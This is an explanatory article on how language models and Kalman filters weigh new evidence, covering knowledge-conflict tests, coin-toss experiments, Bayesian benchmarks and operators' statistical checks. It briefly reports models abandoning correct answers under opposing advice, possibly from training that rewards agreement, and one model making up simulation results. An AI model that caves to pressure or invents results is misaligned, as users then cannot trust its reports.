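Search does not always prevent stale answers. Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* reports an informal test in September 2026 in which Claude, with search enabled, named the iPhone 17 as Apple's newest series after Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro. Claude correctly named the winner of that summer's World Cup. The test could not show whether Claude had found the right information about the iPhone and underweighted it, or had failed to search.

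Some date errors do not come from old training data. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly gave the date as 15 January 2026 but denied that 2027 was the next year. Claude then corrected itself, as did ChatGPT 5.2. Google's AI Overview gave the wrong answer without correcting it, while Gemini 3 answered correctly. A search would not have helped Claude, because it already had the evidence it needed.

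### When resisting the prompt is correct

A model should sometimes keep its answer, depending on how reliable its memory and the document are. Suppose that memory is right with probability m on a certain type of question, and the document with probability c. If their errors are independent and only two answers are possible, then whenever they disagree,

probability that the document is right = c(1 − m) / (c(1 − m) + m(1 − c))

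If the model's memory is right 90% of the time (m) and the document is right 75% of the time (c), the document is right in only 25% of their disagreements, so the model should keep its answer. If the model is only guessing, with m = 50%, the same document is right in 75% of disagreements, and the model should switch. It should also switch if m = 90% and c = 99%, since the document is then right in 92% of disagreements. A model that follows nearly every document, like most of those that saw only the false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's study, gives the document too much weight in the first case.

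Retrieved documents are often unreliable. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and others that 25% of open-domain questions return contradictory evidence, even when the question is unambiguous. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several chatbots repeated misinformation when asked about false claims circulating online, both before and after it published articles on them.

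A true but irrelevant document can also displace a model's trained answer. When Xie and colleagues gave Llama2-7B a single unrelated passage, it took an irrelevant answer from the passage 92% of the time. ChatGPT did so 18% of the time and usually replied that it was uncertain, even though it had answered the same questions from memory. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and others in which, when given additional text, six models disregarded their trained answer in more than 60% of cases, whether or not the text was relevant.

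Some claims in a prompt are too implausible to accept. Llama 4 Maverick correctly rejected a sentence saying that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American politician Rand Paul. The standard test counts this as a failure to follow the context.

A fair test therefore has to establish what each model knows. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) asks every model each question five times without evidence, and keeps only the questions that model answers accurately enough. Researchers also need to specify what the model is told to do, how reliable the document appears to be and whether its claim is plausible. The order of multiple documents matters too. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the seven models tested favoured earlier evidence, whereas PaLM2 had favoured later evidence in 2023.

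The conflicts should also resemble those that occur in real use. Augenstein found that models reject their context more often in tests on artificial datasets than in tests on text retrieved by a search system. The documents should include true corrections as well as false claims. If every document is false, a model that ignores all of them gets a perfect score, even though it would also ignore a true correction.

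## Language models: how far beliefs move as evidence accumulates

A knowledge-conflict test records whether a model switched answers, which doesn't show whether its belief moved by the right amount. To check the amount, researchers need evidence whose correct effect they can calculate, such as coin tosses or draws from a known distribution. They can then compare the model's probabilities with those from Bayes' rule.

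### What 64 coin tosses are worth

Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each prompt described earlier tosses of a coin, usually 64, then 16 new ones, and asked for a prediction. Varying the proportion of heads in both sets let the researchers calculate the belief weight with the earlier formula, w = m × a/S. Here m is the number of new tosses, and a and S are the slopes of the final prediction against the old and new proportions of heads, respectively.

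If a is 0.50 and S is 0.38, then w = 16 × 0.50/0.38, or about 21, so the model gives the 64 old tosses the weight of only 21. The new tosses get 16/(21 + 16), or 43%, of the total weight, when they should get 16/(64 + 16), or 20%. The model overweights the new tosses when w is below 64 and underweights them when w is above 64.

The researchers presented the old tosses either as a record of every outcome in order or as a summary giving only the number of heads and tails. Bayes' rule gives the same prediction from either, because the order carries no information about the coin. The researchers also asked for the prediction in two ways, as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or as the percentage chance of heads on the next toss. A consistent forecaster would give the same number both times.

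The table shows what 64 tosses were worth to each model.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | no usable answer | no usable answer | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
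| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Every model that read a record overreacted to the new tosses, with weights of 20 to 53. Summaries ranged from 9 to 151, so some models overreacted after a summary and others underweighted the new tosses. Qwen3-32B did both with the same summary, depending on the question. Size didn't help. The weights were wrong by a factor of 2.1 on average in the six smaller models and 2.5 in the three largest. (The 25 for Llama-3.1-8B means little, because its answer to that question hardly depended on the record at all.)

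Li and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that doesn't use slopes. They paired a prompt containing a record with one containing a summary when a model gave nearly the same chance of heads after each, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six smaller models, the prediction moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record, while in Qwen3.8-27B it moved 2.5 times as far after the record. When a system summarizes a long conversation to save space, the summary can therefore leave the model's current answer unchanged but alter how it responds to the next piece of evidence. Because the error can go in either direction, no single correction factor would fix it.

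### Layout and sources

Small changes in layout had large effects. In one test, the models continued the sequence of tosses instead of stating an estimate. The correct slope for 16 new tosses after 64 old ones was about 0.20. Llama-3.1-8B overreacted to the new tosses when they began on a separate line, with a slope of 0.36, but ignored them when they continued the old line, with a slope of 0.00. Continuing the old line also lowered the slope from 0.71 to 0.08 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.76 to 0.18 in Qwen3.8-27B.

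Li and colleagues think the cause is that these models store no count of the evidence behind a belief and instead re-estimate its weight from the text they are processing. When they blocked later parts of Llama-3.1-8B's input from using the first 48 of 64 tosses, the influence of the old proportion fell to 34% of its former value and the belief weight to 29%. They also inserted beliefs by editing a model's internal activity directly, which changed its predictions with no supporting tosses in the prompt. In both 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses removed most of the inserted belief, while an unrelated passage of the same length left it in place. Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different architecture, retained the inserted belief about as well as one based on real tosses.

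A source's claim is harder to weigh than coin tosses, because its value depends on how reliable the source is. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time, and otherwise uninformative, puts the chance of heads at 25%. Before any tosses, the prediction should be 0.95 × 25% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 26%. If 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the source is almost certainly right and the prediction should stay near 25%. If 12 are heads, the probability that the source is right falls to about 1%, and the prediction should rise to 72%.

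Few of the models behaved like this. When the question was about the next 100 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B kept the source's figure whatever the tosses showed, and the other five smaller models gave it as much weight as 11 to 288 tosses. Asking about the next toss instead reduced those five weights by factors of 3 to 29. Only Qwen3-32B both trusted an unreliable source less at the start and moved away from the source's figure when the tosses contradicted it.

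### Counting before answering

When Li and colleagues let three of the open models write out their reasoning before answering, the errors with records and summaries nearly disappeared. The models then weighted 64 tosses as if there were 58 to 67, whether they saw a record or a summary. In Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning first corrected both an underweighting of records, whose weight rose from 28 to 63, and an overreaction to summaries, whose weight fell from 107 to 67.

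In its written reasoning, each model stated the old and new counts, added them and worked out one proportion from the total in at least 94% of cases. The remaining errors came mostly from miscounting. For example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that had 27, and gave a 41% chance of heads instead of 42%. The answers matched the true counts in 94% to 99% of cases after a summary of 64 tosses, but in only 64% to 79% after a record. Counting was also slow, with a record of 64 tosses taking a median of 1,900 to 11,100 tokens to process, depending on the model.

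Reasoning did not produce similar agreement among the models on how to use the source's claim, which has no count to add to the tosses. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source once it had tosses to use. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right, and Qwen3.5-122B was about equally likely to ignore the source or average its figure with the tosses.

Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary models with prompts that asked for only a number. The table includes one open model that answered the same prompts.

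| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 18 | 103 | 16 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 67 | 49 | 72 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59 | 59 | 58 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

The proprietary models were much closer to 64 than the open ones. GPT-6 Sol still gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight of a record, so it overreacts to new tosses after a summary. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon ran with reasoning switched off, although Gemini still reasoned on 5% of prompts. Users can't switch off reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote a median of 156 reasoning tokens before answering, so its accuracy may come from counting. The companies don't publish how these models work, so outsiders can't say why they differ from the open ones.

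The experiments show that many models can't keep track of the weight of evidence even for coin tosses, where the correct weight is unusually easy to work out. A coin's chance of heads never changes, each toss is independent, and the counts of heads and tails contain all the relevant evidence. A user who gives a model three product reviews and a news article supplies no such counts, and one person may have written all the reviews.

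### Sticking to an answer and giving in to advice

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) starts from an answer the model has already given, whereas coin experiments start from evidence in the prompt. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026. Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google.

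Gemma chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave it an answer attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this other model, so they could make its advice agree or disagree with Gemma's answer, or replace the advice with "xx" to give none. They also either showed Gemma its earlier answer or replaced that with "xx". When the earlier answer was hidden, Gemma had no record of the first round.

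Bayes' rule gives the correct response to the advice, by the same calculation as for a document that contradicts a model's memory. Suppose the model's confidence in its answer is 0.8, and an adviser with an accuracy of 0.7 disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 0.63, but it should keep its answer. It should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

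Showing Gemma its earlier answer reduced its rate of switching answers from 32.5% to 13.1% averaged over all kinds of advice, and from 85.0% to 39.2% when the advice opposed that answer. Gemma also overreacted to opposing advice. With its answer hidden, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, compared with 1.1 times for advice that agreed. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way question provides no information, yet Gemma switched at least half the time unless its confidence was above 77%. For an adviser with 60% accuracy, that threshold was 92%, when it should have been 60%.

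The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the correct value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Advice | Earlier answer hidden | Earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Two separate effects explain how one model can both keep its answers too often and change them too easily. Seeing its own answer raises the model's confidence by about 0.21, although the answer contains no new evidence. Opposing advice lowers its confidence too much, whether or not the answer is visible. In the example above, confidence should fall by about 0.17, to 0.63. With the answer hidden, it would fall 2.58 times as far, to about 0.37, and the model would switch. With the answer shown, Kumaran and colleagues estimate that confidence falls 2.0 times as far as it should, after allowing for the boost from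 seeing the answer. It would then fall by 0.34 and rise by 0.21, ending at about 0.67, close to the correct value. Because the two effects partly cancel out, a developer who removed only the boost would expose the overreaction to opposing advice.

Further experiments narrowed down why seeing the answer had this effect. When Gemma was asked which of two numbers was even and shown a wrong answer as its own, it corrected the answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. The effect persisted when the cities were fictional and the prompt supplied all their latitudes, which rules out a general preference for text in the prompt over stored knowledge. But when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model, the effect disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the effect depends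 on the answer being the model's own, and compare it with people's tendency to defend choices they have already made.

They suggest that the overreaction to criticism may come from training on human ratings, which can reward agreement with users. This would explain only part of the result, because a model that merely deferred to others should also overreact to advice that agrees with it.

Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. The first two overreacted to opposing advice as well, but o1-preview doesn't expose the probabilities needed to check whether it did too. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. However, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found the same preference for earlier answers in six recent open models, which gave up to 26% more confidence to their own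 answers than to identical answers from a user.

Results like these depend on how researchers measure confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used the probabilities that Gemma assigned to each option, adjusted to match its accuracy. Other studies ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that the option probabilities followed the evidence for an answer and whether it was right, while the stated number mainly reflected how ready the model was to commit to it.

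### Small models that move too little and larger ones that overshoot

The tests described so far added one batch of evidence. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) instead revealed evidence over many turns of a conversation and measured the model's belief along the way. It tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

In the simplest task, a model received 100 coin tosses one at a time and predicted the next. If 75 of the 100 are heads, the correct probability of heads is 76/102, or about 75%. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%. The larger ones distinguished the coins more clearly but frequently overshot, giving probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. Some of the overshoot may come from the wording of the question, because Samanta and colleagues asked the models to choose heads or tails and used the probability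 of each choice as the belief. A forecaster who believes the coin lands heads 75% of the time should still choose heads every time, so a probability near 100% could reflect a sensible choice instead of an exaggerated belief.

Another task doesn't have this ambiguity, because the researchers asked the model directly about the hidden cause. The model saw a person's ratings of 50 films with the titles removed, worked out which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted their rating of another film. The researchers measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones on a scale from 0, a perfect match, to 100. The largest Llama model was better than the smallest at identifying the type of viewer (a distance of 45, compared with 61) but worse at predicting the new rating (53, compared with 28). The correct probabilities came from more detailed information than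 the models received, so even a perfect reasoner would not have matched them exactly, but this doesn't explain why the rating predictions got worse with size.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that models updated their beliefs too little in every case they tested. Their evidence was ordinary text, which has no correct likelihood, so they took the likelihoods from the model itself. For example, they measured the probability a model assigned to the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" when the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen, and again when it was Shakespeare. The ratio of these probabilities is the factor by which the sentence should change the model's odds between the two authors. They compared this factor with the actual change in the odds.

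If a model followed Bayes' rule, plotting its observed change in log odds against the expected change would give a slope of 1. The paper lists slopes for ten models, ranging from 0.295 to 0.482. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a slope of 0.457, which means that evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by about 2.9. The correlation between expected and observed changes rose with model size, from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in the best Llama and Qwen models, so larger models were more consistent but still updated too little.

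Imran and colleagues don't know why the slopes are so low. The slopes were lowest for the least probable sentences, which suggests that the choice of evidence contributed. Random errors in the estimated likelihoods would also flatten the slope, as they do in any straight-line fit. The models had 0.1 to 15 billion parameters and, unlike those in BayesBench, hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

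Larger changes in belief don't necessarily make a model more accurate. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tracked models' confidence as they received successive pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis. Confidence in the true outcome clearly increased in 19 of 21 combinations of model and scientific field. But the model whose beliefs moved most, a version of Qwen3 without reasoning, also had the worst Brier score, so its probabilities were the least accurate overall.

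### Forecasting the next value in a series

Forecasters face the same problem when the quantity itself keeps changing. A common test uses an autoregressive series, in which each value depends on the one before:

next value = μ + ρ × latest value + noise

The constant μ sets the long-run average, and ρ, the persistence, is the fraction of each movement that carries over. If the average is 0, ρ is 0.5 and the latest value is 10, the best forecast is 5. A forecaster who treats ρ as 0.8 will predict 8, overreacting to the latest value. Economists have found that people overreact this way, most strongly when the true persistence is low.

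*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) gave a language model 40 past values as text, asked it to forecast the next ones, and regressed the model's forecast errors on its revisions. A negative coefficient indicates overreaction. The coefficient was negative at all six levels of persistence (ρ), from −0.456 when ρ was 0 to −0.260 when ρ was 1. At −0.456, when the model raised a forecast by 1, the outcome was on average 0.456 below the new forecast. When ρ is 0, past values have no bearing on future ones, so the model had no reason to revise its forecast in response to the latest value.

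In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) showed several models a graph of a time series and calculated the persistence their forecasts implied, meaning how strongly each value carries over into the next. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overstated persistence, as people do, while forecasts from larger models by the same companies implied roughly the true value. The larger models also did better on ten questions about probability and belief that psychologists had used to reveal human errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two.

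This is the reverse of the pattern in BayesBench, where the larger models overshot more. The studies used different models, questions and ways of reading the answer, and any of these could explain the difference. Bini and colleagues' models were released in 2023 and 2024, and the forecasting test doesn't show how current ones behave.

### Exact posteriors with reasoning and code

None of these experiments shows whether the models are unable to apply Bayes' rule or just don't apply it when they answer immediately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this by giving models the same problems with and without reasoning, and then with the ability to run code.

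Filbry and colleagues first checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives one of two rival candidates a 60% chance and the other 50%, when exactly one of them must win. Someone could sell it a bet on each, at 60 cents and 50 cents, with a payout of one dollar. The model would pay $1.10 and receive $1 whoever won. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and it exists only if the probabilities break a basic rule of probability. The researchers asked three models about future events in 30 scenarios. When each question went to a separate chat, more than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch book in nearly every test. When all the questions were in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

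In the main tests, the model gathered evidence step by step. In ProteinWorld, an invented laboratory, it had to identify one of eight fictional classes of protein by choosing among six experiments. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and the exact distribution of results for each class, so the correct posterior was known. The researchers invented new names and numbers for each of five worlds, so no model could have been trained on them. The other test was Twenty Questions, in which the model had to identify an animal. Nobody could specify the true likelihoods for this game, so the researchers asked the model for its own and checked whether its beliefs followed from them.

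They measured the gap between the model's posterior and the correct one using KL divergence. Suppose three classes start out equally likely and produce a positive result with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. After two positive results, the weights are 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, so the posterior is about 76%, 23% and 1%. A model that reported 95%, 4% and 1% would have correctly identified the most likely class but greatly underestimated the probability of the second. Its divergence would be about 0.24 nats.

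Without reasoning, all five models in these tests made large errors after only a few experiments, even when the posterior had a simple formula. On ProteinWorld, the newer models often picked the right favourite but gave it too much or too little probability, so they both overreacted to evidence and underweighted it. The errors also harmed the search. The models' final probability for the true answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a program that followed Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. On Twenty Questions, the weaker models ended with almost no probability on the right animal.

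Three of the models could also reason before answering, which nearly eliminated their errors on the simpler version of ProteinWorld, regardless of how many experiments they ran. Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program throughout. The models set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors. They also tended to recheck correct results for thousands of tokens. Reasoning improved results greatly on Twenty Questions, but even Gemma 4 31B's beliefs stayed mostly consistent for only about ten of the twenty questions.

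In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the posterior had no exact formula, and the only practical way to find it was to average over many simulated cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but using reasoning alone, it could not run a simulation. It sometimes made up simulation results, and its posteriors were badly wrong. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation, and both its divergence and its disadvantage against the Bayesian program fell close to zero.

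These results show that ignorance of the rule isn't why models fail when they answer immediately. They also weaken the case for updating beliefs in separate software instead of in the model. Filbry and colleagues found that a system of this kind and a reasoning model that updated its own beliefs had similar success at the task. They still recommend keeping a written record of the current probabilities, partly because models contradict themselves between chats.

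### Whether the calculation carries over to ordinary use

The coin experiments provide the strongest evidence that reasoning models combine observations without being told to. Li and colleagues asked only for a prediction, with no instruction to use Bayes' rule, and the models that reasoned chose to count the tosses and combine the totals. Many current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, reason by default, so a user who asks one for a probability may well get this behaviour without requesting it.

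ProteinWorld, however, gave the models the hardest part of the problem, which is how probable each result is under each hypothesis, and left them only the arithmetic. A user who asks whether a rumoured merger is true provides no such numbers, so the model has to judge how likely each report would be if the rumour were false, and whether the reports are independent. If one report should multiply the odds by 4, two independent reports should multiply them by 16, but two copies of the same agency story should multiply them by only 4. Code can't correct a wrong judgement about independence. Twenty Questions did make the models supply their own likelihoods, but it scored only consistency, so a model with badly wrong likelihoods could have got a perfect score.

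People also often want something other than a probability, such as a forecast or a judgement. In BayesBench, models that identified the type of viewer fairly well still made poor forecasts of the viewer's ratings. In the same study's medical task, the larger models became good at recognising patients who exaggerated or played down their symptoms. The best gave about 80% probability to the right description partway through the conversation. Yet the larger models' errors in judging how urgent the case was hardly fell as more symptoms arrived. For several models, stating the patient's description in the question reduced those errors, which means they had identified something useful but hadn't applied it.

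Conversation can change how models respond to evidence. Samanta and colleagues gave models the same facts about a personal dispute from an online forum, either as plain text or through a simulated chat with the person who posted it. Models gave a lower probability that the person was at fault during the chat. In the medical task, talking to the simulated patient lowered the final probability of the correct level of urgency in five of the seven models, even when the patient described the symptoms accurately. Those models were older and didn't reason before answering. No comparable experiment has tested whether a current reasoning model weighs evidence correctly in a conversation where nobody asks it for a probability.

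## Detecting underweighted evidence in a deployed system

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew the right answer before they tested a system. Operators of a deployed system usually don't, so the tests they can run depend on what they can record. A system that predicts a stream of observations produces a new prediction error at every step. Other systems produce only forecasts, whose outcomes arrive later or never. Operators who can insert their own evidence can directly measure how much the system updates.

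### Testing a stream of prediction errors

A Kalman filter predicts each reading and also the typical size of its own error, so an operator can compare the errors with what the filter expected. The usual measure is the normalised innovation squared, or NIS:

NIS = (prediction error)² / (P⁻ + r)

This is the same number that a gate compares with its threshold. If the filter's assumptions are right, it averages 1 for a single measurement, or n for n measurements that arrive together. *Online tests of Kalman filter consistency* (2016) notes that this average can be checked on live data, without knowing the true state. Over 100 independent readings of a single measurement, the average should fall between 0.74 and 1.30 about 95% of the time. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) calls a filter overconfident if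 its average is above such a range and underconfident if it is below.

The overconfident filter in the random-walk example used q = 0.01 when the true q and r were both 1. It calculates a variance of 0.095 + 0.01 + 1, or about 1.1, for its prediction errors. Their actual variance is 4.57 + 1 + 1, or about 6.6, so the mean NIS is about 5.9.

The whiteness test checks whether successive prediction errors are related. Engineers call a sequence white if its values are uncorrelated over time. According to *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015), an optimal filter leaves white errors because it has already extracted all the information in the data. A filter with too low a gain leaves part of each error in its estimate, and that part reappears in the next error. For the random walk, if A is the actual variance of the forecast's error, then

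covariance of successive prediction errors = A − K(A + r)

This covariance is zero only when K equals the correct gain, A/(A + r). It is positive if the gain is too low and negative if the gain is too high. In the overconfident filter, A is 5.57 and K is 0.095, so the covariance is 4.94 and the correlation is 4.94/6.57, or about 0.75. With 100 readings from a correct filter, the correlation would rarely fall outside ±0.2 by chance.

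### Why NIS can't identify the cause

NIS checks only the filter's total predicted variance. As with the ensembles described earlier, a filter can have the right total but the wrong gain, or the reverse. All the filters in this table track the same random walk, whose true q and r are both 1.

| Assumed q | Assumed r | Gain | Mean NIS | Correlation of successive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 1 | 0 |
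| 0.01 | 1 | 0.095 | 5.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.059 | 5.94 | 0.095 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.095 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.618 | 5.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.03 | −0.33 |

The third filter underweights its readings as badly as the second, but its mean NIS is perfect because it overstates the sensor's noise by just enough to offset its overconfidence about the random walk. The fifth has the same high NIS as the second, but its gain is correct. Raising q alone in response to that NIS would make the fifth filter give new readings too much weight.

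Chen, Heckman and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependence in Kalman Filter Tuning*, found the same ambiguity in a related statistic that compares the filter's estimates with the true state, which engineers know only in simulations. For a moving particle, every pair of process-noise and measurement-noise settings along a curve looked consistent. They resolved this by changing the time between readings. A longer gap gives the particle more time to drift but leaves the sensor's noise the same, so errors in the two settings that cancel out at one interval no longer cancel at another. The curves for different intervals crossed only at the true values.

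The same method reveals the fault in the third filter in the table. If the filter uses only every tenth reading, with its assumed q multiplied by ten to match, its mean NIS rises from 1 to about 2.8. An operator can run this test on stored data without changing the live system.

Correlated errors don't always mean that the gain is wrong. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) reports a filter that failed the whiteness test on vaccination numbers, although its errors for hospital cases and deaths came close to passing. The failure occurred because the researchers had filled in an input with a smooth curve between data points. The mismatch between this curve and the real input changed slowly, so consecutive errors were similar. Persistent disturbances, such as a steady wind pushing a vehicle off course, can also produce correlated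 errors. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) describes a filter that learns the pattern of such disturbances by making its prediction errors as uncorrelated as possible. In these cases the filter is still missing information, but raising the gain may be the wrong way to supply it.

### How gating makes a filter look healthier

Many systems calculate NIS only from the readings that pass the gate. The gate has already removed the largest errors, so the average comes out too low. Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, proved how large this effect is for a linear filter with Gaussian noise and correct settings. For two measurements at a time and a gate that accepts a fraction p of valid readings, the mean NIS of the accepted readings is

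2 × (1 + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)/p)

The average is 1.685 at p = 0.95 and 1.907 at p = 0.99, instead of 2. It falls further if several readings pass the gate and the filter keeps only the one closest to its forecast. With two readings inside a 95% gate, it is about 0.91.

Calculating the mean normalized innovation squared (NIS) from accepted readings alone can hide a filter's overconfidence. Suppose that a filter takes one measurement at a time, its prediction errors have 5.9 times the variance it expects, and its gate should accept 95% of valid readings. The gate would reject about 42% of them, and the rest would have a mean NIS of about 1.2, which looks almost normal. (This ignores the effect of the rejected readings on later forecasts.) The rejection rate would be far above the expected 5%, so operators should record it and calculate a second NIS that includes the rejected readings. A high rejection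 rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the filter is wrong, because some of the rejected readings may be sensor failures.

The bias can also damage a filter that adjusts itself. In Or's simulation of 1,200 tracking runs, a filter tuned its assumed measurement noise to bring the NIS of accepted readings to the textbook value of 2. Its assumed noise ended at 0.797 times the true value. Assuming less noise narrows the gate, and the filter accepted 91.0% of the readings. When it aimed for the corrected value instead, its assumed noise ended at 1.042 times the true value and it accepted 93.9%. Its average position error was also lower, at 4.1 compared with 4.9, but the margins of error on these two figures overlap.

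### Interval coverage

Many deployed systems make forecasts instead of tracking a sensor. If operators keep the forecasts and later learn the outcomes, they can check interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. The overconfident random-walk filter forecasts its next reading with a 95% interval of about 2.1 units either side, but its true errors are large enough that only 58% of readings will fall inside that interval.

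Like NIS, coverage depends on the total variance, not the gain. The third filter in the table has exactly 95% coverage, although its gain is less than a sixth of what it should be. The fault can be detected from the timing of the misses. Because the filter corrects so little of each error, a reading outside the interval is followed by another nearly 40% of the time, compared with 5% in a correct filter.

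### Regressing errors on revisions

To see whether forecasts move far enough, economists compare the error that remains after a revision with the revision itself:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

If a forecaster has used the new evidence fully, the revision won't help predict the remaining error, and the slope b will be zero. A positive slope means that forecasts that have just risen are usually still too low, so the forecaster underweights new evidence. A negative slope indicates overreaction.

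Suppose a system correctly gives an event a probability of 0.5, then receives a signal that is right 80% of the time. It should move to 0.8 or 0.2, but it moves only to 0.65 or 0.35. After a favourable signal, the revision is 0.15. The event happens in 80% of these cases, so the remaining error averages 0.8 − 0.65 = 0.15. Unfavourable signals give the same figures with the signs reversed, so the slope of the remaining error on the revision is 0.15/0.15 = 1.

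In general, let g be the share of the correct move that the system makes. If the correct move is D, the revision is gD and the average remaining error is (1 − g)D. The slope is therefore

b = (1 − g)/g = 1/g − 1

A system that makes 80% of each correct update has a slope of 0.25, and one that makes 25% has a slope of 3. With 100 resolved forecasts like those in the example, the estimated slope would have a standard error of about 0.27, which is small enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from a slope of 0.

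Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, derived this relationship and applied it to professional forecasts of US inflation from 1969 to 2010. The slope was positive, which in one interpretation means that forecasters gave new information less than half the weight they would have given it with perfect information.

However, they used the average of many people's forecasts, which can underreact even when no individual does. Suppose many forecasters share a prior with variance 1, and each sees a private signal with noise variance 1. Each correctly moves halfway to their own signal. The private noise cancels out in the average forecast, which moves halfway to the truth, so its slope is 1 even though each forecaster's own slope is zero. An operator who averages the answers of several models with different information should therefore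 run the regression on each model separately before concluding that any of them underweights evidence.

Random variation in a system's answers lowers the slope. If chance raises the new forecast by 0.05, it raises the revision by 0.05 and lowers the error by the same amount. In the example, random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the new forecast would reduce the slope from 1 to about 0.38, and a standard deviation of 0.15 would reduce it to zero. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so operators should average several answers before calculating the slope. Random variation also makes the negative slopes in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* harder to interpret. When past values have no bearing on future ones, forecasts that only vary randomly would have a slope of −0.5, close to the −0.456 that the study measured in that case. The model's revisions were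 still unjustified, but the slope doesn't show how much the model changed its forecast in response to each new value.

### Why output calibration can point the wrong way

In the example with the 80% signal, events to which the system assigns a probability of 0.65 happen 80% of the time. A calibration check would show that these forecasts are underconfident, but they are so because the system is overconfident about its starting belief.

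The same fault can also make forecasts overconfident. Suppose the starting belief is 0.9, again correct, and the 80% signal points the other way. The correct posterior is about 0.69, but a system that moves only halfway there ends at about 0.80. If the signal supports the belief, the correct posterior is 0.97 and the system ends at 0.94. The system is overconfident after contrary evidence and underconfident after supporting evidence, so a calibration check that mixes the two cases may find little wrong. Splitting the forecasts by the direction of their last revision separates the two errors, and the regression in effect does this.

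### The movement test

When outcomes are unavailable, operators can check whether a series of beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule. A Bayesian's next belief should on average equal the current one, because a Bayesian should already have made any change they could predict. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use it to compare how much beliefs move with how much certainty they gain. For a yes-or-no event with a current probability p and a next probability p′,

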